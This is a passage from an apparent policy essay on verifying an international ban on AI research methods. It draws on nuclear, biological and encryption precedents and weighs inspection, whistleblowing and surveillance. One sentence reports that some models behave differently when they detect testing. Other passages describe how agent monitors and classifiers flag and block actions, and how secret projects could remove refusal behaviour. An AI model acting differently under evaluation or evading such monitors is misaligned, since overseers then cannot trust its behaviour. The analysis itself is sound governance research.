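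A few hundred nuclear inspectors can cover most of the world because they monitor material and buildings. They don't read physicists' email, and most people never meet an inspector. Inspectors of large AI clusters could probably work similarly. But an optimiser is not a physical material, so nobody could measure and account for quantities of it as inspectors do for plutonium.

### Where safeguards worked and where they failed

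Safeguards originally concentrated on what governments had declared. Iraq exploited this by running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which a government gives more information and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Such visits can work, as they did in 2019 and 2020, when inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, according to the IAEA director general's statement to its board in June 2025. But the protocol is voluntary, and in 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that the agency had not known about.

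In 1992, samples taken by IAEA inspectors indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let the inspectors see two suspicious sites, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its programme. When that agreement collapsed, it expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy 14 years before the test, but other governments could not agree on a way to make North Korea stop that they were willing to carry out. The agency's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's tasks.

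India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Still, far fewer other countries have acquired nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. South Africa gave up the six bombs it had built, and inspectors then checked its account of the programme.

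Inspectors share the credit for this with the United States, which protected allies that might otherwise have built a bomb and put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they tried. The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* reports that Poland, Japan and South Korea are now considering weapons of their own as American guarantees lose credibility. States would need similar reasons to comply with a ban on AI methods, and a promise of military protection may be a poor substitute for a technology that governments expect to transform their economies.

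Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its facilities almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several of them. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA could not locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium in November 2026. The uranium was enriched to 60% before the attacks, so it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025), but by November 2026 it had been unable to check the stockpile for 17 months.

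The agency can't rule out that Iran diverted the uranium, but it has not found that Iran did so. Its board referred the case to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Whether or not that is true, it shows a problem for the MIRI draft agreement, which would also back inspections with the threat of force. A government has a reason to refuse an inspection if it expects the inspection to help someone choose targets.

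### What secrecy did for the bomb

Nuclear physicists tried to restrict their own publications before any law required it. In 1939, Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to keep quiet about chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway. By 1940, American physicists had agreed to hold papers back. One withheld paper reported Enrico Fermi's finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by their own measurements of graphite, relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much withholding the paper contributed to that choice.

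In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. If well-known AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, other governments could likewise suspect a secret project.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category of secret information called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material for them. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Soviet Union still tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the American design. Many historians think that spying saved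 the Soviet programme a year or two, but that a shortage of uranium had more effect on its pace.

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of whether secrecy can protect a method, because its central idea is a way of arranging the parts so that one explosion sets off a larger one. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked it out in 1951, and the United States tested it the next year. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on the same idea in 1955, Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. These countries had some hints from spies, fallout and foreign scientists, but their own laboratories did most of the work. Secrecy gave the United States a lead, but it did not permanently stop any country with a large weapons laboratory.

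American officials also wanted to know how far public information could take a newcomer. From 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design for a plutonium bomb, but they could not have built it because they had no plutonium.

In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a journalist who had pieced together how it worked from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He blocked publication in March, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to a nuclear war.

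The order lasted about six months. Researchers showed that the government had left reports with similar information on the open shelves of a Los Alamos library. Then a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had reconstructed much of the design. The government dropped the case the next day, before the appeals court could rule, and the magazine published the article in November. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article.

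Judge Warren's reasoning would fit the graduate student's optimiser well, since it would help someone else reach a dangerous result sooner. But Warren was dealing with a narrow subject and a weapon whose effects everyone knew. The law restricts general tools less. Physicists may publish ordinary research on lasers, although lasers can enrich uranium. In 2001, the US Department of Energy classified parts of a laser enrichment process that a private Australian company had developed, but by then the purpose of the work was plain. A better optimiser is more like a better laser, and officials would have to stop it before anyone had put it to a dangerous use.

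### The plan to own every dangerous plant

Manhattan Project scientists wanted some international control of nuclear weapons even before the first one was used in war, according to Old Dominion University's *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, published a plan for such control, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the advisers who drafted it, and Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of the ideas. The report is the closest historical precedent for asking whether a dangerous technology requires a world authority.

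The report argued that a treaty against bombs would fail if it relied on inspection alone. The plants that supply reactors can also supply bombs, so if countries ran them, inspectors would have to judge what each government intended. Inspectors would need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, and able scientists would not want to spend their careers as policemen. A large force of foreign inspectors would also cause constant friction. Countries would go on competing, and each would have to suspect that its rivals were about to break the agreement.

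The proposed remedy was an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. National laboratories could continue with safe activities, such as making isotopes for medicine. The authority's inspectors would no longer have to decide why a country was running an enrichment plant, because any such plant outside the authority's control would be a violation. The authority would also do its own research, including on nuclear explosives, so that it would recognise new dangers. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

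For AI, this would mean an international body that owned all the large clusters and did the frontier research. A secret cluster would be illegal whatever it was computing, so inspectors would not need to read its code. The main current proposals, the MIRI draft and Plan A, do not go as far, and leave clusters with governments or companies, under inspection. Ownership would help much less with methods, because someone could think of an optimiser anywhere, while uranium came from mines that the authority could buy. The report could offer a way to control research on explosives only because few people had any reason to do it except to make weapons.

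Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added a rule that Security Council members could not veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and did not trust an authority in which the United States and its allies would have a majority. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three years later.

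Governments eventually built something close to the arrangement that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had rejected. The IAEA opened in 1957, countries kept their own plants, and inspectors checked what they did with them. In the nearly 70 years since, nuclear weapons have not spread as widely as the report's reasoning would suggest. The report was right about some of the details, since Iran's dispute with the IAEA is partly about what a government intends to do with enrichment plants that have peaceful uses. But it underestimated how well imperfect inspection could work alongside alliances and export controls.

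Governments have also tended to avoid agreements that require giving inspectors a lot of access. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks in early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow three inspections a year to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have required inspections. A similar compromise on AI would limit the largest training runs, which inspectors can find most easily, and leave out small experiments on methods.

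### Pauses and bans in biology

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They were especially worried about bacteria given new antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. Researchers in the West appear to have complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them when the feared accidents did not happen.

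Asilomar is an encouraging example of self-restraint, but it was an easy case. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and some of the scientists best placed to do them had asked for the pause. It lasted months and covered a short list of experiments, so biologists could keep joining DNA for other purposes. AI companies could agree on a similar list, perhaps covering experiments in which AI systems improve their own training. A ban on general methods would be more like forbidding anyone to find a better way of joining DNA.

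Later pauses dealt with gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other organisms new and sometimes dangerous abilities. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, but changed its advice after they revised their papers. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal, and granted the licence. Both papers appeared in 2012. Before then, flu researchers had announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to about a year.

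In October 2014, the US government paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review risky proposals one by one. In May 2025, an executive order by President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. The order also ended federal support for such research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and required officials to find ways to oversee research that the government does not fund.

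Cutting off government funding requires no police, and it works well where researchers depend on that funding. Frontier AI research depends mostly on private investors, so a cutoff would affect university laboratories more than the companies closest to the frontier.

Even in this narrow field, officials have found it hard to say what the rules cover. The NIH paid for experiments in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, which critics called gain-of-function research. In 2024, a senior NIH official told Congress that the work fit a general definition of the term but not the one in the government's rules. Biologists can at least infect an animal to see whether a virus has become more dangerous, but nobody has an equally direct test for whether an optimiser brings superintelligence closer.

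The ban on making genetically modified babies has a clearer boundary. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried no serious penalties. Several scientists abroad had known about his plans, and none stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

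A third child was born from the same project, and nobody has publicly confirmed another such birth since. So the ban has held fairly well, with little surveillance. It has two advantages: producing an edited baby takes a clinic, doctors, parents and nine months, and one violation does not endanger everyone else. The ban also does not cover the method the project used, CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that thousands of laboratories use legally. The equivalent for AI would be a law that bans training a particular kind of system but does not restrict research on methods.

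### A treaty broken in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 members and no inspectors. Its central article does not mention research, because the same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

The Soviet Union co-sponsored the convention, but at about the time it signed, it was setting up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and worked on turning anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Marburg virus into weapons. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak but couldn't prove it, and some independent experts found the Soviet explanation plausible.

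Foreign governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Researchers then mapped the locations of the Sverdlovsk victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

The Soviet dictatorship kept a programme with tens of thousands of staff largely hidden for more than 15 years, so a big secret project is not bound to leak. A government team working on AI methods could be a hundred times smaller. There were no inspectors, so we don't know whether they would have caught the Soviet programme. Negotiations to add inspections ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would probably miss violations and might expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research.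 AI companies and governments would have much the same objection to anyone reading their training code.

### How AI compares

The five cases differ in ways that make some of them much easier to control:

| | Physical footprint | Cost of copying | Suppliers | Civilian use | Ease of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Reactors and large chemical plants | High, since every kilogram takes the same work | A few governments and their contractors | Some reactor fuel | High: instruments identify it |
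| Encryption | An ordinary computer | Almost nothing | Anyone who can program | Banking, shopping, private messages | High for standard methods |
| Pathogens | A small laboratory | Low, since they reproduce | Nature, hospitals and many laboratories | Medicine and vaccines | High for known species, low for the effect of a new change |
| AI chips | Small singly, but a frontier cluster fills a large building | Very high without an advanced factory | A few designers, and mainly one manufacturer | Very wide, from chatbots to science | High for the chip, low for what it computes |
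| AI methods | None to store, a few chips to test, thousands to use at the frontier | Almost nothing | Tens of thousands of researchers | Most of machine learning | Low, because the effect at large scale is uncertain |

AI chips are the closest match to plutonium, but they are harder to control because almost every country wants more of them, whereas most countries have no plutonium and do not want any. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish legal from illegal uses of equipment that companies own in huge numbers, which is the judgement that the Acheson–Lilienthal report's proposals were meant to avoid.

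AI methods are more like encryption and are harder to recognise, though a violator still needs chips to benefit from them. The nuclear precedent therefore supports controlling methods indirectly, by inspecting the places where someone could use them on a large scale. Secrecy laws might add a few years' delay, as they did with the hydrogen bomb, but mostly for unpublished methods that few people know.

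In these cases, governments restricted materials, particular experiments or particular uses, usually without watching the public. None of the cases includes a lasting worldwide ban on improving a general method with wide civilian use. If a dangerous AI system came to need only as much hardware as an ordinary company owns, inspectors would have to look for a forbidden purpose inside buildings with legitimate uses, as they would have had to with Biopreparat.

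## What inspectors would have to watch

Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI methods would have even less to look for than inspectors at the vaccine plants that hid Soviet weapons research. Scher lists 28 measures that governments could use, from rewarding informants to screening the code on a company's servers. Five of them, such as having leaders condemn secret projects, would produce little evidence by themselves but could make violations less likely. Scher thinks some of the others are not ready to use and some may prove undesirable.

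### Three kinds of violator

Scher considers three kinds of violator, and a measure that works against one may be useless against another:

- Secret state projects. A government with good security could run its own programme, perhaps in hidden data centres, and inspectors might not know that it exists.
- Known companies. OpenAI, DeepSeek or Prime Intellect (an American company that trains models across scattered sites) would be very good at the forbidden research. But such companies generally obey the law, and inspectors know where to find them.
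- Academics and small groups. Some might carry on out of conviction. Scher expects them to make progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach to AI.

The graduate student with the optimiser would belong to the third group if she ignored the ban.

### How many researchers there are

To watch researchers, inspectors would first need to know who they are. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups:

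| Group | Rough number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Papers and announcements from six developers name 2,708 contributors, and other companies publish no such lists |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | An estimate of attendance |
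| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Ten companies have about 896,000 staff, most of whom do no chip research |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had 8 million users in April 2025 |

Scher's working figure is tens of thousands of people. A list of 30,000 names would cover about one person in 270,000 worldwide, while a list of 10 million would cover one in 800.

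The shorter list is enough only while the skills for frontier research remain rare. It is also easier to find out who has worked on a frontier model than who might invent a method for one. The student has never worked for an AI company, so she would appear, at most, on a list of conference attendees. Someone who had learned from online courses might appear on neither list.

### Finding secret projects

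Scher lists eight measures against secret projects and puts whistleblowers first. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Offenders fund those rewards, but a secret government laboratory would be unlikely to pay a fine, so other countries would have to provide the money. The MIRI draft does not require cash payments, and Scher and colleagues warn that some people would see such payments as paying citizens to betray their own countries. But the draft would cancel any contract that stopped an employee from reporting a violation and would offer informants and their families asylum.

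*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors should meet employees regularly in person. It also suggests that employees should be allowed to see, in confidence, some of their employer's declarations, so that an engineer could point out a false statement.

Whistleblowing works better against large projects. Suppose that each person on a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any year, and that they decide independently. With 500 staff, the chance of at least one report within a year is

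1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

but with ten staff it is only about 5%. Even 0.5% may be far too high for a dictatorship. If 20,000 people worked at Biopreparat for 15 years before one of them revealed its size to the West, that is one report for every 300,000 years of work. At that rate, a project with 500 staff would produce a report about once in 600 years. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, and no treaty gave them a safe way to report, so a modern programme should do better, but nobody knows how much better.

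Scher's next two measures both involve intelligence gathering. Agencies would intercept the communications of high-risk researchers and organisations, look for payments for chips or new staff, and talk to people close to the researchers. They would also search for projects nobody had suspected. Arms control treaties have permitted some intelligence gathering since the 1970s. They let countries monitor one another with satellites and other technical means, and forbid them to interfere with that monitoring. But Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave physical traces, and research needs relatively few chips. Rule-breakers who act out of conviction may be easier to find, since some would publish their results. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads scientific journals for signs of undeclared nuclear work.

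Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted research or worked in neighbouring fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a similar right to question staff at a facility. If each interview took an official one working day, including preparation and notes, 136 officials could see 30,000 people once a year. People who lie may contradict their colleagues or the company's records. Baker and colleagues would restrict the questions to an agreed list to protect trade secrets. An interviewee's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but the interviewee might then be afraid to report a project run by that government.

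Scher would also pay for research into lie detection, although he ranks it seventh of the eight. The CIA and the National Security Agency give all their staff polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. If 30 of the 30,000 researchers were violators, a test that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would flag 24 violators and 2,997 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be guilty, so a test like this should never count as proof. Scher thinks that even a weak test could show where to investigate further. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

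Warrants let inspectors look much more closely at far fewer people. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search of their files and computers could find evidence. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search, which would prevent both lax domestic enforcement and speculative searches by foreigners.

The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. After the Executive Council approved an inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Ansari points out that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous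 monitoring. With only 20 a year in each country, inspectors would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to tell them where to go.

Undercover officers could also run sting operations, offering researchers illegal work or trying to rent chips for it. Police run similar stings in drug and terrorism cases. They could make people wary of joining a real project, but would catch only those willing to deal with strangers.

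### Inspecting known companies

Under the ban, a company such as OpenAI could still sell access to its existing models but could not develop better ones. Scher lists twelve measures for checking such companies, and the first is automated code review. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors, such as a new training algorithm. Companies already use similar software to find bugs. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system was given all the code and could recognise forbidden work, which requires a definition of that work that officials can apply consistently.

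Human auditors would also work full-time inside selected companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. These inspectors check familiar equipment against written procedures, whereas an auditor at an AI company would have to recognise an unfamiliar idea among thousands of routine code changes.

Software on work computers could record what researchers do. In the strictest version, researchers would work in secure rooms without their phones, as some government staff do when they handle secrets. Scher puts these rooms last among the twelve measures. The rooms would also do nothing about an idea that someone had at home and discussed with a friend.

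Other measures rely more on honesty. Companies could register research plans, keep records for inspectors and submit results for review before publication, though reviewers would see only what researchers submitted. At least five employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was going on, much as American executives have to certify their companies' accounts. This would be cheap, and prosecutors could charge people who signed false statements, but Scher thinks it would not stop a highly competent violator.

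Inspectors could also test finished models. If a model performed better than its training compute and the permitted methods could explain, someone had probably used better methods or data. This would be evidence of forbidden research even if nobody had observed it. But researchers cannot yet predict a model's capabilities well, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Scher would therefore treat a surprising result as a reason to investigate.

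If the ban also covered chip research, inspectors could check chip designs by working with the three main suppliers of chip design software and the few factories that make advanced chips. This would affect very few people outside the chip industry.

### Watching declared chips

Most of Scher's five measures for monitored clusters are about what the chips compute, and he prioritizes checking training code for new methods. Software could also use chips' power use and memory traffic to classify what they are doing, as cloud companies do to catch customers who secretly mine cryptocurrency. Reviewing training data would be harder. Methods for proving which data a developer used are not ready, and an agreement would still have to define which improvements to data are forbidden.

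Baker and colleagues study a narrower problem, which is how to check rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They propose six layers of checks:

1. Security features inside the chips record what the chips do.
2. Devices on the cables between chips copy samples of the data passing through.
3. Sensors measure power use and other physical signals, and inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for them.
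4. Whistleblowers report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations independently.

Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to defeat all six. The technical layers still need substantial research and testing. The layers that rely on people could start soon, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also expect the layers to protect one another, because someone who tampers with the sensors may need helpers who could reveal the tampering.

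The third layer is similar to nuclear accounting. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips running continuously provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work explains 7 million, the company has to account for the other 200,000. But if inspectors can measure only to within 1%, they could miss 72,000 chip-hours, as much as 100 chips provide in the month. That may be acceptable for a limit on frontier training, which needs thousands of chips. It would be a serious gap in a ban on methods, because many useful experiments need fewer than eight H100s.

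Covering every chip in the world's data centres would take millions of sensors. Inspectors could use far fewer with one per rack of servers, but the measurements would be less precise. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small experiments, partly because checking them could mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. A ban on methods cannot exclude small experiments so easily.

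### Where inspection becomes mass surveillance

None of these measures involves watching everyone, but some come much closer than others. The table lists them roughly in order of intrusiveness. The figures of 5,000 and tens of thousands come from the two papers, and the rest are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What inspectors watch | Whom they learn about | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and the location and power use of declared chips | Companies that make or own chips | Hardly anyone as an individual |
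| Company code, research plans and papers | Technical staff at AI companies | About 5,000 |
| Interviews and employment records | Researchers in or near the restricted fields | Tens of thousands |
| Everything on work computers | Staff at high-risk organisations | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| Homes and private files, with a warrant | Named suspects | Perhaps hundreds |
| Private messages of known researchers | The researchers and everyone they write to | Up to millions |
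| Signs of unknown projects | Anyone with the skills and some chips | Up to tens of millions |
| What people ask AI systems to do | Everyone who uses an AI system on monitored chips | Hundreds of millions |

At the top of the table, inspectors monitor machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates checks on a chip's location as "Not Invasive". The measures in the next few rows would be a real burden on researchers, but would apply to them only because of their jobs. Many countries similarly require banks to record their traders' phone calls, and few people would call that mass surveillance.

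Mass surveillance usually means collecting information about large numbers of people without a particular reason to suspect any of them. Searching a suspect's home under a warrant is very intrusive but doesn't meet that definition, whereas reading private messages in bulk does. If 30,000 researchers each write to 100 people, agencies could see messages from as many as 3 million people, though many of the contacts would overlap. Most of these people would have no connection with forbidden research.

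Agencies that look for unknown projects by starting with chip sales, electricity use and tips from informants can mostly leave the public alone. But if dangerous research needed only an ordinary computer and widely available skills, these clues would help little, and agencies would have a strong reason to search everyone's communications.

The student's case shows how much a moderate system would miss. Officials might interview her once a year and review her papers, but her experiments would run on a few chips that nobody monitored. If she lied about the optimiser, they would probably learn of it only when someone submitted it for use on a large cluster. To catch her at home, they would need either a warrant and some reason to suspect her, or monitoring that would also cover millions of other people.

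Even a system that stopped short of mass surveillance could cause harm. Scher warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Files on 30,000 scientists and their friends would help a government silence its critics, including scientists who thought the ban was a mistake. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of some Americans. The new powers would therefore be less of a departure from current practice, but officials could also combine the new files with information they already have.

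### When AI systems do the research

These counts assume that people do the research. At present, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and inspectors can look for either. Scher expects that a project will need only chips once AI systems are good enough at AI research. Interviews, employment records and whistleblowers would then be much less useful, because a violator could run more copies of a model instead of recruiting more scientists. Baker and colleagues think some people would still be involved, such as managers and the technicians who maintain the data centres. They also suggest training AI systems to refuse forbidden work and report it, though the people running a secret project could remove this behaviour.

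It is hard to judge how close AI systems are to doing research by themselves. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test within fifteen months. But reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one, and Anthropic says public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

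In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works without people, so a secret project at that time would probably still have needed some human researchers.

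Anthropic worked out these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to assess AI's work. Even if the figure is exactly right, research need not be going 26% faster, because the people who do the rest of the work can hold everything up. A formula called Amdahl's law describes this. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

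1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With p = 0.26 and s = 10, the factor is about 1.3. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, the factor would be only 1.35. Raising p to 0.9 while keeping s at 10 would bring it to about 5.3. The calculation treats the index as a share of working time and ignores Claude's help with other tasks, so the true effect could be larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people checking code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

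Once a model can do AI research by itself, inspectors have to watch inference as well as training. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors would therefore have to find small clusters as well as large ones. Destroying the model would not solve the problem, because training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. Barnett concludes that preventing such a model from being trained would be far easier than controlling it afterwards.

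Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, partly because doing so seemed unlikely, as of August 2025, to advance superintelligence much. Anthropic's index makes that assumption less reliable for an agreement that begins in 2027 or later.

For monitored chips, Scher suggests classifiers that examine everything users ask, everything the model answers and any other software it uses. AI companies already check for dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and he thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the classifiers covered every conversation would be much harder. Inspectors would also need to monitor nearly every cluster able to run the model.

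Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents gives an idea of the workload. According to Mint, software checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions in August 2026 and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks and sent about 50 to people. Business Today says one or two transcripts per thousand were flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people looked at roughly one in every one to two million. Inspectors could probably have software do most of the reading too, but these figures do not show how many violations the software missed. Inspectors would also have to check companies and governments that might not cooperate, while Anthropic was checking its own agents.

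Scher's point that monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people is reasonable for agents running experiments inside a company. But a chatbot conversation also records what a person wrote, perhaps about an illness or a divorce, and many people would object to a government classifier reading it even if no official ever did. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of a billion harmless conversations, it would raise 100,000 false alarms. A student could cause one by asking for help with a permitted homework exercise on optimisers.

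One of Scher's alternatives is to let chips run only approved models. Inspectors would then need to know which model was running but not what anyone had typed into it, which would be much better for privacy. Deciding which models to approve would be difficult, because nobody can yet prove that a model is incapable of AI research. The closest precedent is the software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher says has a poor record.

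Another option is to keep models from learning to do AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and requiring new models to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Such models would be less useful to ordinary programmers. The rule also would not affect capable models that already existed, so governments would have to stop developers from releasing them and thieves from stealing them.

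### Data centres that nobody has declared

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a ban on research, because inspectors can review code and inference only on the chips they know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the control of chips into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the third to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous systems falls, because small sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. They cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but might still leave about a million unaccounted for. Many of these may belong to small companies with nothing to hide, so the figure is an upper limit on hidden computing power,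 not an estimate of it.

Their conclusion strengthens the case for starting early, while a dangerous system still needs a large site. It also implies that more surveillance of the public would have limited use. Reading everyone's messages might not reveal a military project whose staff worked on a closed network. Checking chip sales or protecting one whistleblower might do more.

Peter Barnett notes that a state unwilling to let inspectors into its military data centres may be just as unwilling to open its secret research programmes. Even if that state is obeying the ban, its rivals have no way to know. He is somewhat encouraged by the START treaties on nuclear weapons, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But those inspectors were counting missiles and warheads. A government could show them its weapons without revealing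 how they worked, which is much harder to do with research.

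## Whether enforcement needs a single world authority

Both governments involved in the START inspections had agreed to them. A ban on AI methods would also have to deal with governments that don't join, or that sign and then keep inspectors away from their research. Critics think only a singleton, an authority above every state, could make such governments comply. Other supporters of a ban would rely on weaker arrangements.

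### Four political forms

| | Who decides | Who can refuse | What happens to a state that refuses or takes in banned researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laws alone | Each country's legislature and courts | Every other country | Nothing, unless other governments choose to put pressure on it |
| A US–China agreement that others join | The two governments, by consensus | Either of the two; other countries only under heavy pressure | It loses access to chips, then faces sanctions and possibly an attack |
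| A treaty body with inspectors | A board of member governments, usually by majority | Any state, by staying out or withdrawing | The inspectors report it, and the members decide whether to act |
| A singleton | One authority at the highest level | Nobody, for long | The authority overrules its government, by force if necessary |

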